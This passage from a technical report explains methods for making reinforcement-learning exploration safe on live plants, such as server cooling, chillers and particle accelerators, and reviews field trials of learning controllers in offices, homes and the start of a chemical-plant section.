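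## Can exploration on a live plant be made safe?

Engineers can make exploration safer on almost any plant, but they can guarantee its safety only if they already know something about how the plant responds. Methods differ in how much of this knowledge they require, and in whether they limit constraint violations on average or prevent every one.

### Average limits and step-by-step limits

Much research on safe RL adds a budget to the ordinary objective. Each step has a cost *c* as well as a reward *r*. For a server aisle, the cost might be the number of degrees by which the air exceeds its temperature limit. The controller's task is to find the policy that solves

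$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c_t\right] \le \kappa ,$$

where κ is the budget. Because the second condition is an average, it permits rare but severe breaches. Suppose the limit is 27 °C and, leaving discounting aside, the budget allows an average excess of 0.05 °C. A policy that holds the aisle at 27.05 °C all year meets the budget. So does a policy that keeps to the limit for 99.5% of the year and lets the aisle reach 37 °C for the other 44 hours. Counting breaches instead of degrees doesn't help, because 28 °C and 40 °C would then cost the same.

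Bloor and colleagues distinguish safety during learning from safety afterwards. They write that process plants typically need their limits to hold at every step in both periods, whereas standard constrained RL mostly ensures only that a finished policy meets them on average. During learning, the usual procedure subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the average cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under budget. If λ starts too low, it rises only after the controller has breached the limits too often, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a plant.

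A limit on the probability of a breach at each step is stricter, but the permitted probability has to be very small. If it is 0.1% and the steps are independent, then each day a plant with 288 steps a day has a 25% chance of at least one breach. Keeping the risk for a whole year below 1% requires a probability of about one in ten million per step. No plant runs long enough to check this figure by counting breaches, so it has to come from assumptions about the plant and its disturbances.

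Checking a finished policy is easier. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) describes a policy trained in a simulated home that then passed a mathematical check that it would stay within its temperature limits, with a margin of about 2 °C. The check came after training, so it didn't cover the actions the policy tried while learning.

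### How far can the fans slow down?

Suppose a server aisle is at 24 °C and its limit is 27 °C. Engineers estimate that each 10% cut in fan speed will eventually warm the aisle by 0.8 °C, give or take 0.4 °C. Disturbances, such as a burst of computing, can add up to 1 °C. To guarantee that the aisle stays within its limit, the controller has to assume the worst on both counts. For a cut of *x* per cent, that means

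$$24 + 1 + 1.2\,\frac{x}{10} \le 27, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x \le 16.7 .$$

The largest safe cut is therefore about 17%. Suppose the controller tries smaller cuts for a while and the data narrow the estimated effect to 0.8 ± 0.1 °C per 10% cut. The worst case falls from 1.2 °C to 0.9 °C, and the largest safe cut rises to about 22%. Since fan power varies with the cube of speed, the possible saving in fan power rises from about 42% to 53%, although the room hasn't changed. If the effect were known to be exactly 0.8 °C, the limit would be 25%. More data about the fans could not raise it beyond that, because 1 °C would still have to be reserved for disturbances.

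Luo and colleagues used an uncertainty margin in a similar way on their chiller plants, but set it at one standard deviation rather than a worst case.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, describe safe exploration as a cycle. A better model enlarges the zone in which the controller can safely act, and data from the larger zone improve the model, until neither can improve further. They also prove that the zone can't grow unless data from inside it give information about conditions outside it, which requires assuming that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. Their algorithm caused no safety breaches on standard control problems, but the conditions were easier than on a live plant because they assumed no randomness and could start each run from any state they chose.

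### Why checking one step ahead is not enough

The fan calculation uses the temperature after the aisle has settled, because an action can pass a check of the next reading and still make a later breach unavoidable.

Suppose a chiller plant supplies water at 5 °C, with a limit of 7 °C, and stopping one chiller would warm the water by 0.3 °C every five minutes. A one-step check, which looks five minutes ahead, predicts 5.3 °C and allows the chiller to stop. But if a stopped chiller has to stay off for two hours, the water will pass 7 °C within 35 minutes. The check first predicts the breach half an hour after the chiller stops, which is too late for the controller to prevent it.

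Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining safety for pairs of states and actions. Let *F*(*s*, *a*) be the set of all next states that the uncertain model considers possible after action *a* in state *s*. A set *Z* of pairs is a feasible zone if, for every pair (*s*, *a*) in it,

$$s \text{ is within the limits, and every } s' \in F(s,a) \text{ has some action } a' \text{ with } (s',a')\in Z .$$

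The second condition ensures that the controller always has another acceptable action. Stopping the chiller fails this condition because it leads to a state where every available action breaks the limit. The zone therefore includes the water at 5 °C with both chillers running, but excludes stopping one of them.

### Bounds on the size and rate of actions

The simplest protection is to limit the range of each setting and how far it can move in one step, as the engineers did on Google's server floor. Software can enforce these bounds, but the plant's readings are guaranteed to stay within their own limits only if every permitted combination of settings is safe.

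Limiting how fast a controller can change settings gives people and fallbacks time to react. If the fans can slow by at most two percentage points every five minutes, a 17% cut takes 45 minutes. But small steps in the wrong direction can still add up to a dangerous setting, so a rate limit also needs a fixed range of allowed settings or someone watching the readings.

### Safety filters

A safety filter passes on the learner's action if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with the nearest safe one. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* proposes this rule for data centres:

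$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}} \lVert a' - a \rVert .$$

In the fan example, a requested 30% cut would become a cut of about 17%. When an action includes several settings, engineers must also decide how many degrees of water temperature count as much as a 10% change in fan speed, because this affects which safe action is nearest.

The hard part is finding which actions are safe. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) proposes using logged data to learn how each action changes the next reading. This method needs no physical model, but it predicts only one step ahead, and logs from a plant run under fixed rules may not show what the actions do.

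Control barrier functions limit how quickly a plant can use up its safety margin. Let *h*(*s*) be a measure of the margin that is positive when the plant is within its limits, such as 27 °C minus the aisle temperature. The filter allows only actions for which

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0<\alpha\le 1 .$$

With α = 0.2, an aisle at 24 °C can warm to at most 24.6 °C in the next step, and an aisle at 26 °C to at most 26.2 °C. The temperature can approach 27 °C but never cross it, provided some available action always satisfies the condition. For the chiller, the temperature margin alone doesn't ensure that such an action exists. The filter would let the chiller stop, and ten minutes later no available action would satisfy the condition. Engineers would need a function that also includes the time until the chiller can restart, and a model of the plant to prove that the function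 works.

A predictive filter looks further ahead. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) proposes a filter that searches for a sequence of actions to follow the learner's action. The sequence must keep the plant within its limits and end in a state from which the plant can stay safe. If the filter finds one, it lets the learner's action through. Otherwise, it changes the action. A filter that planned two hours ahead would not let the learner stop the chiller. Such a filter works with any RL algorithm, but the probability of staying safe depends on how accurate the filter's model is. That model needs to predict only the readings that have limits, so it can be simpler than a simulator that also has to predict energy use.

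Other researchers have tried to reduce the dependence on a model. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) describes a filter that uses no model of the building and adjusts the heating according to the measured room temperature and the electricity price. *When World Models Lie* (2026) presents a filter that adapts to the recent prediction errors of its learned model. This filter improved safety in simulation and on hardware but has no formal guarantee, because it can respond to errors only after they appear.

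### Shields built from formal rules

A shield is a filter built from explicit rules, such as "a stopped chiller stays off for two hours" and "a running chiller always has a running pump". Software combines the rules with a simplified, finite-state model of the plant. It works backward from the forbidden states to find every state from which a breach is unavoidable, then blocks all actions that could lead to those states. For the chiller, the model would record the water temperature range, which machines are running and how long ago each one switched on or off.

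The guarantee covers every future step, but only for the simplified model. If a valve sticks and the model has no state for a stuck valve, the shield may approve a dangerous action. Adding detail also quickly increases the number of states. With ten temperature ranges and four chillers, each either on or off with 24 possible timer readings, the model has about 53 million states before adding the weather or the load. The action masking at Darmstadt enforced a minimum run time of three hours for each heat and power unit without checking future steps. According to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), filters with rigorous guarantees typically need a prohibitive amount of expert knowledge or don't scale to many problems of interest.

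### A trusted backup controller

In the Simplex design, a simple and well-understood controller takes over when the learner brings the plant too close to a limit. The fallbacks at Darmstadt and on the two Trane plants work this way. Actions don't all need to be checked in advance, but the switch has to happen early enough that the backup can recover from whatever state the learner leaves the plant in.

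Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, apply the idea to a controller that learns during operation. The learner may act only within an inner region, which extends a fraction η of the way to each limit. In the server aisle, with a normal temperature of 24 °C and η = 0.6, the backup would take over at 25.8 °C. The remaining 1.2 °C allows for delays in sensing, computing and moving the equipment. The backup uses the latest readings to update a simple physical model and calculates how to bring the system back to the inner region. Mao and colleagues prove that this works if the model's error stays below a known bound. They acknowledge that the bound may not hold in unpredictable surroundings, and add a mechanism that estimates the error and compensates for it. The learner also trains on the backup's actions, so it can learn to recover by itself.

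On a real four-legged robot that had first trained in a simulator, the learner needed at most 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, or five minutes in total, to walk safely with the backup switched off. A policy trained in simulation with randomised delays and friction did not keep the real robot within its limits. In a separate simulation of rough, icy ground, two rival backup designs failed, one because the robot fell and the other because it hit something. The new backup completed the course on its own in 55.5 seconds. With the learner, it took 45.3 seconds and used 19% less energy.

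Most plants already have a backup in their rule-based controller. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) proposes using it as the trusted reference for data-centre cooling, where the risk is highest early in exploration. However, the rule-based controller's good record comes from conditions that it mostly created itself. When it takes over from a learning controller, it may have to start with a hot aisle, an empty storage tank and a chiller that can't restart for an hour, a combination its rules might never have allowed.

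### Expanding outward from known safe settings

Bayesian optimisation is a way to find good settings in few trials. It is better suited to settings that stay constant for a while, such as the tuning parameters of a PID loop, than to decisions that must change with every reading. It usually fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*) for every setting *x*. The uncertainty is small near settings already tried and grows with distance from them.

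The safe version also models each reading that has a limit *u*, and tries only settings for which

$$\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x) \le u .$$

The search starts from settings already known to be safe. Each trial reduces the uncertainty about nearby settings, which usually adds some of them to the safe set. The search can't cross an unsafe gap, so it may miss a better setting on the other side.

The guarantee depends on β, the number of standard deviations the software allows for. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) examined SafeOpt, a popular family of these algorithms, in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. As far as they knew, every earlier implementation had replaced the theoretically justified β with a rule of thumb, usually 2, and so lost the guarantee. A valid β depends on a mathematical measure of how irregular the unknown function is, and engineers currently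 have no reliable way to derive a limit on that measure from what they know about a plant. Their numerical experiments showed that both problems can lead to breaches.

They propose basing safety on two assumptions that engineers can judge more easily, a limit on measurement noise and a limit *L* on how much a reading can change per unit of change in the setting. In the fan example, *L* is 0.12 °C per percentage point, so the first trial can therefore cut the setting by up to 16.7%. Suppose the controller tries 16% and the aisle settles at 25.3 °C. After the 1 °C for disturbances, 0.7 °C of margin remains, enough for another 5.8 percentage points. The controller can now go to about 22% without revising its estimate of *L*.

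### Tests on particle accelerators

The most thorough physical tests of safe Bayesian optimisation come from particle accelerators, which use magnets and electric fields to steer and speed up a beam. Like many cooling plants, these machines typically lack simulators accurate enough for tuning, so operators adjust them by trial and error. Particles that stray from the beam can damage the equipment, and a protection system stops the beam if too many are lost.

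Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, tested several algorithms on the High-Intensity Proton Accelerator at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institut. They aimed to reduce beam losses without exceeding any of 224 limits on signals that could stop the beam. Their main method samples settings near the best one so far and then searches along the most promising direction. It tries only settings that its model predicts are safe, and each step can cover no more than 10% of the permitted range.

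| Beam | Magnets adjusted | Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low current | 5 | Nelder–Mead, a standard search method | Stopped the beam at step 12 |
| Low current | 5 | Bayesian optimisation without safety limits | Stopped the beam at step 19 |
| Low current | 5 | Safe versions | Reduced losses without stopping the beam |
| Full production current | 16 | CMA-ES, another standard search method | Stopped the beam after 50 steps |
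| Full production current | 16 | Safe version that adjusts one magnet at a time | Stopped the beam after 110 steps |
| Full production current | 16 | Main method | Finished two runs without stopping the beam |

The safe versions did better than the others, but one of them still stopped the beam. The full-current test used an earlier configuration, which had no safety margin and combined the 224 limits into one. Kirschner and colleagues think this made the uncertainty estimates wrong, and recommend more cautious settings, such as a 10% margin. They also warn that no method can guarantee safety if the machine behaves in a way the algorithm doesn't account for. Two successful runs are too few to estimate how often the main method would fail.

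A test at Los Alamos relied only on bounds for safety. In *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026) adjusted seven settings of a linear accelerator. Each step could change a phase by at most 0.05 degrees and an amplitude by at most 0.02%, within narrow overall ranges. Every run began with seven measurements at a known safe setting. After 50 steps the software switched from Bayesian optimisation to extremum seeking, which makes small local adjustments without a model and can follow a drifting machine.

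In all six runs, losses ended about a quarter lower than at the start. But in the three runs that used a month or more of past records, losses rose at first, with single readings up to 23% above the starting level. Records from the last week were more useful, probably because the machine had drifted. A safe set learned from old data can go out of date in the same way. Leon and colleagues had time for only one run with each set of data, and they say practical use would need more attention to safety than step and range limits provide.

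### What every guarantee assumes

The main objection to all these guarantees has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A guarantee that covers the first experiments needs a model of the plant, a bound on the model's error, or a starting region that people already know to be safe.
2. A plant without a faithful simulator lacks these things, because nobody has tested a model of it and its records don't show what untried actions would do.
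3. The guarantee is therefore only as good as an assumption that nobody has proved.

Exploration can't be guaranteed safe without some prior knowledge of the plant. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) studies a system whose next reading is *ax* + *bu* plus noise, where *x* is the present reading and *u* is the action. If *a* and *b* could be anything, no first action is certain to be safe. In a heated room, for example, a large enough *b* would make the room too hot whatever heating the controller chose. Yang and colleagues likewise call safe exploration without any model "almost impossible".

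If a 10% cut in fan speed really warmed the aisle by 1.5 °C, which is outside the assumed range, a supposedly safe cut of 16.7% could take it to 27.5 °C, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the danger.

The second premise is too strong, though. A faithful simulator has to be accurate about almost everything the policy might do, whereas a bound only has to err on the safe side. An engineer who can't tell whether the effect of the fans is 0.7 °C or 0.9 °C may still be confident that it is below 1.2 °C. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) argues that engineers find a limit on the rate of change more intuitive than the abstract measure that SafeOpt needs. The settings that a plant's present controller uses also have a good safety record already. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about telephone networks, where current practice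 can supply the safe starting settings.

Schiffer and Janson's own guarantee requires only a range for *a*, a range for *b* and one controller that is already safe. They also found that limits can unexpectedly help with learning. In the earlier example, the cooling valve's effect was hidden because the action was always in constant proportion to the reading. Near a limit, a safe controller has to depart from that proportion. If disturbances push the plant near a limit often enough, the controller can learn *a* and *b* from these departures without any deliberate exploration. Their proof covers only one reading and one action, but they suggest room temperature control as an application.

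Small first steps also make a wrong bound less dangerous. Suppose the fans' true effect is three times the assumed worst case, or 3.6 °C per 10%. A first cut of 2% would warm the aisle by only 0.7 °C, and the measurement would reveal the mistake before the controller made a larger cut. A stuck damper or a sudden change in the plant could still invalidate a bound that earlier trials supported.

### Slow plants and fast ones

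This reply works best for slow thermal plants that are stable on their own. In a heated room, a bad setting takes effect gradually, the temperature tends to settle, and restoring the old setting usually restores the old temperature. People can see when the temperature is about to cross a limit, and a brief breach causes discomfort rather than damage.

Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues (2019) worked with Siemens on such a case in *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning*. Their algorithm tuned a radiator's PID controller in a room simulated with weather measured in the Swiss city of Zug. It ran about one trial per day and took account of the outdoor temperature. Over one heating season of about 145 days, it reduced a combined penalty for discomfort, valve wear and heating effort by 32% compared with the existing tuning. Fiducioso and colleagues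 describe the method as provably safe, but they set β to 2, the shortcut that Fiedler and colleagues later criticised. Mistakes would have had mild consequences, because the constraints concerned slow heating, overshoot and valve movement.

Slow plants can still be dangerous when an action is hard to reverse, as with the chiller that has to stay off for two hours. A crude bound must then cover the full two hours, which may leave little room to explore.

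On fast or unstable plants, a crude bound helps much less. In a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat, a rise in temperature can speed up the reaction and so release more heat. If an error grows by 20% at each step, a deviation of 0.5 °C becomes about 4.5 °C after 12 steps. Past a certain temperature, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, and no backup controller can regain control. A bound wide enough to cover such a process may rule out every experiment, while setting a narrower one requires an accurate model, which the plant lacks. Durkin and colleagues note that process systems are highly sensitive to even brief instability, and consider it infeasible to run partly trained controllers on real chemical plants.

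Exploration is practical on accelerators because a failed trial usually causes downtime rather than equipment damage. Beams respond almost instantly, but a separate system can stop them before they do much harm. Operators still try hard to avoid failed trials.

### Methods used on infrastructure in service

On working cooling plants, engineers have used the simpler methods: bounds on actions, margins for uncertainty, and fallbacks to the old controls. Safe Bayesian optimisation has tuned the Swiss accelerator at full production current during dedicated test sessions. Operators of SuperKEKB, a particle collider in Japan, have a Bayesian tool for tuning beam injection. According to *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025), the tool must keep stray particles below a threshold so that the machine does not abort the beam.

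Methods with stronger mathematical guarantees have been used less in the field. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) finds that every use of RL on accelerators so far has handled safety by penalising breaches of safety limits, restarting after them or restricting the actions, and that none has a formal guarantee. The survey presents barrier functions and constrained RL as future alternatives.

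Many of these installations also have protection that the learner can't switch off, which safety standards generally favour. *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (2026) reports that at the ISAC accelerator in Canada, the optimiser's commands can't bypass the safety system, and a metal cup automatically blocks the beam at its source after a trip.

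## What do trials in offices and homes show?

Offices and homes are among the safer places to try a learning controller, but few researchers have run trials there. Khabbazi and colleagues searched for every peer-reviewed field trial of MPC or RL in the heating, cooling and ventilation of buildings. They counted 2,892 papers on the subject, of which 104 (4%) described a total of 206 field tests. Fourteen of the 104 reported tests of RL alone, and two reported tests of both RL and MPC.

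The review reports that every RL team trained its controller in a simulator before installing it. "Simulator" here includes neural networks fitted to data, which were the most common kind, ahead of EnergyPlus and simple thermal models. The Google and Trane controller is therefore included, although its networks learned only from the plants' own data. Mulayim and colleagues describe a probable exception, a 2016 trial in a test room in Leuven, Belgium, where the controller had no earlier training and learned from 15 days of switching the equipment on and off. The field trials therefore provide almost no evidence about controllers that start learning in a real building without earlier training.

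Trials in real buildings are still scarce. *Reinforcement learning for control and optimization of real buildings* (Kannari, Wessberg and colleagues, 2025) found few real installations and a lack of long-term studies. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues published a review of building control in November 2026, and its example of a move from simulator to building comes from a trial in the summer of 2023.

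### Three ways to overstate a saving

Researchers have to estimate how much energy a building would have used under its old controls on the same day, because nobody can measure it. Khabbazi and colleagues identified three common choices that seem to make the estimated saving too large.

In 54 of the 206 tests, researchers compared the real building under the new controller with a simulation of the building under the old one. Suppose the new controller uses 90 kWh and the old one would have used 100, a true saving of 10%. If the simulation puts the old controller's use 8% too high, the saving appears to be 17%. If it is 8% too low, the saving appears to be 2%. Building models often have errors as large as the savings researchers are trying to measure. These errors could go either way, but the tests with simulated baselines reported higher average savings for both energy and cost, in homes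 and in commercial buildings. There were too few such tests to check the difference statistically. Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that researchers, who tune these models by hand and are under pressure to publish good results, may unconsciously favour settings that make the old controller look wasteful.

Another choice is to control only some of the rooms. In winter, a controller might let an empty office cool down, which draws heat through the walls from the offices next door. Suppose the office normally uses 50 kWh of heat a day and now uses 37, but 6 kWh of the difference comes from its neighbours, whose heaters replace it. The office's own meter shows a saving of 26%, while the building has saved only 7 kWh, or 14% of the office's normal use. Most of the commercial tests, 110 of 154, covered only part of a building.

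The third is to stop too soon. Walls and floors store a lot of heat, and a controller can appear to save energy by letting them cool. Suppose a building needs 100 kWh of heating a day, and its structure releases 30 kWh when it cools by 1 °C. A new controller that saves nothing else, but leaves the structure 1 °C cooler after three days, will have used 270 kWh instead of 300. If the old controller then takes over for three days and warms the structure back up, it will use 330 kWh. The comparison shows a saving of 18%, although the new controller has only shifted some of its heating into the old controller's period. Over two periods of 30 days, the same 1 °C of cooling would produce an apparent saving of 2%. Switching controllers often, as the Google and Trane trials did by alternating daily, evens out the weather but repeats the transfer of stored heat at each switch.

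The table gives the average savings in the tests that Khabbazi and colleagues compared, with longer tests counting for more. It leaves out tests with simulated baselines, and the last row also leaves out most tests that covered a small part of a building.

| Buildings and measure | Weaker design | Stronger design |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial, energy | Part of building: 27% | Whole building: 13% |
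| Commercial, cost | Part of building: 26% | Whole building: 12% |
| Homes, energy | Part of building: 25% | Whole building: 23% |
| Homes, cost | Part of building: 22% | Whole building: 17% |
| Homes, cost | Under a week: 57% | A week or more: 22% |

The evidence is strongest for the first row, because a difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004). The gap is much smaller in homes, perhaps because a controlled room is a larger share of a house than of an office block. The 57% in the last row rests on few tests, since only 13 short tests of any kind remained at that stage. Khabbazi and colleagues suggest heat flow and stored heat as possible explanations, but the tests also differed in their buildings, equipment and electricity prices. Selective publication may also contribute, because results from short tests vary more and a team has little reason to write up a three-day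 test that went badly.

### What remains after filtering

Khabbazi and colleagues then excluded the tests with these weaknesses. Removing simulated baselines left 152 tests, removing most tests of small areas left 82, and removing those shorter than a week left 69. They also removed 16 tests with too little reported detail about their design, which left 53 tests from 30 papers. In total, the filters excluded 71% of the papers.

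In those 53 tests, the average cost saving was 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. The energy savings were 22% and 15%, respectively. Individual results ranged from a slight increase in energy use to a saving of 60%.

These figures pool MPC and RL, so they don't measure how well RL performs on its own. Most of the tests used MPC, and the averages for homes come entirely from MPC because all three RL trials in homes on the review's list lasted five days or less, too short to pass the filter. The three longest trials of RL alone in commercial buildings give a better idea of its performance. A mixed-use building in Nashville saved 13–14% of its energy over a year, the two Google and Trane sites saved 9% and 13% over three months, and an office in Pittsburgh saved about 17% over 78 days. All three trials compared RL with measurements of the old controls. They suggest savings similar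 to the pooled average, but three trials are too few to establish a typical figure for RL.

The published savings are also less precise than they look. Only 9% of the papers gave confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have moved the result. An owner can't rely on a reported saving of 13% if the data are also compatible with 2%.

Some of the 13 papers that discussed costs reported cheap equipment. One system for an apartment in China needed $50 of smart sockets and temperature sensors, and a small commercial building in New York State recovered the cost of its MPC equipment in 13 heating months. Labour is a bigger obstacle. A Danish team estimated that MPC would recover about €1,200 over ten years in a low-energy house, which would pay for only a few days of an engineer's time.

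### An office near Zurich

*Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 trial by ETH Zurich, the Politecnico di Torino and their partners that recent reviews still cite. The trial took place in a 23-square-metre office, usually occupied by one or two people, in a research building in Dübendorf. Cool water runs through pipes in the office's concrete ceiling. Every five minutes the controller adjusted the valve on those pipes to try to keep the room between 22 °C and 24 °C during working hours without using too much cooling energy.

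The controller used soft actor-critic, an RL algorithm that trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. The algorithm also rewards some randomness during training so that the policy keeps trying different actions. The researchers trained the controller entirely in a simple model of the room, which they had fitted to two weeks of records. On a further week of records, the model's typical error was about 0.6 °C, which is large for a comfort range only 2 °C wide. They trained 30 versions of the policy and kept the one that best balanced energy use and comfort.

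The policy did not learn from its experience in the office. When the building's operators lowered the water temperature from 19 °C to 18 °C in July, the cooling power rose from about 600 to 750 watts. The researchers then trained a new policy in the simulator before continuing. The building's default controller took over whenever the connection failed.

The trial compared it with the best of three sets of on-off rules. These rules pre-cooled the room before dawn, using start times and thresholds that the researchers had tuned in simulation.

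| Compared with the best rules | Cooling energy | Time and degrees outside the comfort range |
|---|---|---|
| In simulation | 15% lower | 20–26% lower |
| In the office, at 600 watts | 9% lower | 69% lower |
| In the office, whole trial | About the same | 68% lower |

RL improved comfort in the real office far more than the simulator had predicted, but the energy saving disappeared. The most likely reason is that the comparison was weak. The rules ran for only six days, from 24 to 29 June, and RL then ran through most of July and August. The researchers used a crude formula to adjust each day's results for outdoor temperature and sunshine. It doubles the measured cooling and discomfort for a day with half the average sunshine, although neither is likely to be proportional to sunshine. With at most six days under the rules, one or two unusual days could change the result a lot.

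The office also exchanged heat with the rest of the building. On 16 August somebody opened the door to the next room, which was at about 22 °C, and the office temperature dropped sharply. The controller correctly closed the valve, but the cooling had come from equipment outside the experiment.

In simulation the policy used 29% more energy than an idealised MPC controller that knew the room's physics and the coming weather perfectly. Silvestri and colleagues didn't test MPC in the office, where it would have had neither advantage.

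### A test room in Berkeley

*Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in a six-desk room at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Heated mannequins replaced people, and a supply of carbon dioxide imitated human breath. This removed the uncertainty about occupants, although the weather was real.

The controller was a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action and picks the highest-valued one. During the day it had only four options, because the damper could let in the minimum of outdoor air or open fully, and the chilled water could be at 6.7 °C or 10 °C. The researchers had hoped to include fan speed and more settings, but the number of combinations made training too difficult. They trained the network in a simulator calibrated with measurements from the room, using four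 days of weather. After training, it chose an action every 15 minutes, with no further learning.

In late summer and autumn 2023, RL ran for 9 days and fixed rules ran for 22. On days with an average outdoor temperature below 24 °C, RL used 16.8% less energy than the fixed rules after adjustment for the weather. It saved energy by opening the damper to cool the room with outdoor air and by using warmer chilled water.

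On hot days the policy had almost no advantage. On one hot day, it kept the chilled water at 10 °C as the afternoon grew hotter, and the room became too warm. A separate safety routine lowered the water temperature after an hour. Guo and colleagues couldn't establish why the policy failed. They suspect that the training data included too little hot weather and that the simulator rarely, if ever, produced a room already above its setpoint with water too warm to cool it back down. Their training runs were also inconsistent, even with only four options.

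The fixed rules were easy to beat on mild days because they kept the damper at its minimum and the water at 6.7 °C all day, whatever the weather. Ordinary rules could open the damper whenever the outdoor air was cooler than the air returning from the room, and warm the water when demand was low. The test shows that the controller found these improvements in a simulator and that they worked in a real room, but it doesn't show that finding them required RL.

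### Are good rules enough?

A fairer comparison would be with the best rules engineers already know how to write. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes a set of such rules in Guideline 36. One of its methods, trim and respond, repeatedly moves a setpoint a little in the direction that saves energy, then moves it back when enough rooms need more heating or cooling.

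Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has a two-storey test building with five office zones on each floor, served by a rooftop air-conditioning unit. For *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* (2024), researchers ran conventional rules, Guideline 36 and RL controllers in the building, then used a calibrated model of it to estimate the results over a full year.

| Energy use compared with conventional rules | Guideline 36 | RL |
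|---|---|---|
| Field measurements, hourly average | 45% lower | 66% lower |
| Modelled year | 42% lower | 54% lower |

RL used about 38% less energy than the good rules (Guideline 36) in the field and 21% less in the modelled year. The annual figure is more useful to an owner because every controller faces the same weather in the model, whereas the field tests had to take place at different times. But that figure depends on the model being right about all three controllers.

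The Guideline 36 rules alone achieved more than three-quarters of RL's annual saving over the conventional rules. An owner who replaced the conventional rules with RL and credited RL with the full 54% cut would be overstating its effect, because most of the cut came from abandoning poor rules. In a building that already follows Guideline 36, the expected saving from RL is closer to 21%, a figure that comes from one small building used for research.

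*Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)*, a study of measured results from 17 projects, calls ASHRAE Guideline 36 the recognised best practice but says that existing buildings have been slow to adopt it, partly because owners lack convincing field evidence. The guideline's benefits may depend on how engineers install it. Huang, Yoon and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Unveiling the Role of Deployment in the Performance of ASHRAE Guideline 36* by simulating six cases in the Oak Ridge building.

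RL beat well-tuned rules on energy at Oak Ridge and on comfort near Zurich, while the Berkeley test didn't include well-tuned rules. The Oak Ridge result is the strongest evidence that RL can improve on good conventional control in an office, but nobody has shown that the margin would be similar in an ordinary occupied building.

### A house in Indiana without a simulator

Mulayim and colleagues tested RL in an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana, without first building a simulator for training. The 1920s house has a heat pump, with less efficient electric heaters as a backup. The trial lasted a month, while all earlier RL trials in homes added up to only 43 days.

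The controller combined RL and MPC. It contained a small thermal model of the house and a set of weights for comfort and energy use. Every hour, it planned the next 24 hours and sent a new setpoint to the thermostat. Before installation, it learned the model and weights from about a month of records by fitting both the temperatures and the actions of the existing controls. This was meant to give it a safe starting policy. After installation, it updated the model and weights every night with the latest data.

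Because the records contained mostly constant setpoints, the models that predicted temperatures most accurately had not learned what the controls do, as also happened at Google and Trane's chiller plants. Several versions of the model were more accurate than the one the researchers chose, but when the researchers simulated an hour of full heating in those versions, the house warmed up far too little.

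The researchers compared the month of RL with an MPC controller and the ordinary thermostat, which had run in the same house two winters earlier. Adjusted for outdoor temperature, RL used 20.9% less energy than the thermostat (95% confidence interval about 3% to 38%), and MPC used 18.1% less (about 4% to 31%). The difference between RL and MPC could easily be due to chance.

RL achieved much of its saving by keeping the house colder. The average indoor temperature was 18.3 °C under RL, 19.1 °C under MPC and 19.9 °C under the thermostat. When the researchers also adjusted for indoor temperature, RL's saving fell to 8.0% and MPC's to 11.3%. The occupants reported discomfort three times under RL. The first time was on the second day, when the temperature had dropped, and the controller then gave more weight to comfort. The other two were when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants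 had requested for the night.

RL needed less work than MPC. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installation in another house would take four days for either controller, and that the control work would take two more days for RL or five for MPC.

The nightly learning was less successful. Most of the values in the model were still changing when the trial ended, and one had become physically impossible, implying that sunshine cooled the house. The researchers suggest two causes. The thermostat often used more or less power than the controller had planned, which made the data misleading. The controller also never explored, because the researchers wanted to see how it would perform in normal use.

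## What has been achieved in chemical works and other process plants?

A controller's mistake in a chemical works can spoil the product or, at worst, start a fire, while one in an office or a house usually leaves somebody too hot or too cold. A few chemical plants have nevertheless used learning controllers. The best-documented controller has run a distillation column at a synthetic-rubber maker in Yokkaichi, Japan, for more than four years.

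### A column that people ran by hand

The column belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was part of JSR Corporation until April 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber. Distillation heats a mixture so that the substances with lower boiling points evaporate first and rise. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, so small changes in the heat supply or the level of liquid in the column can affect its purity.

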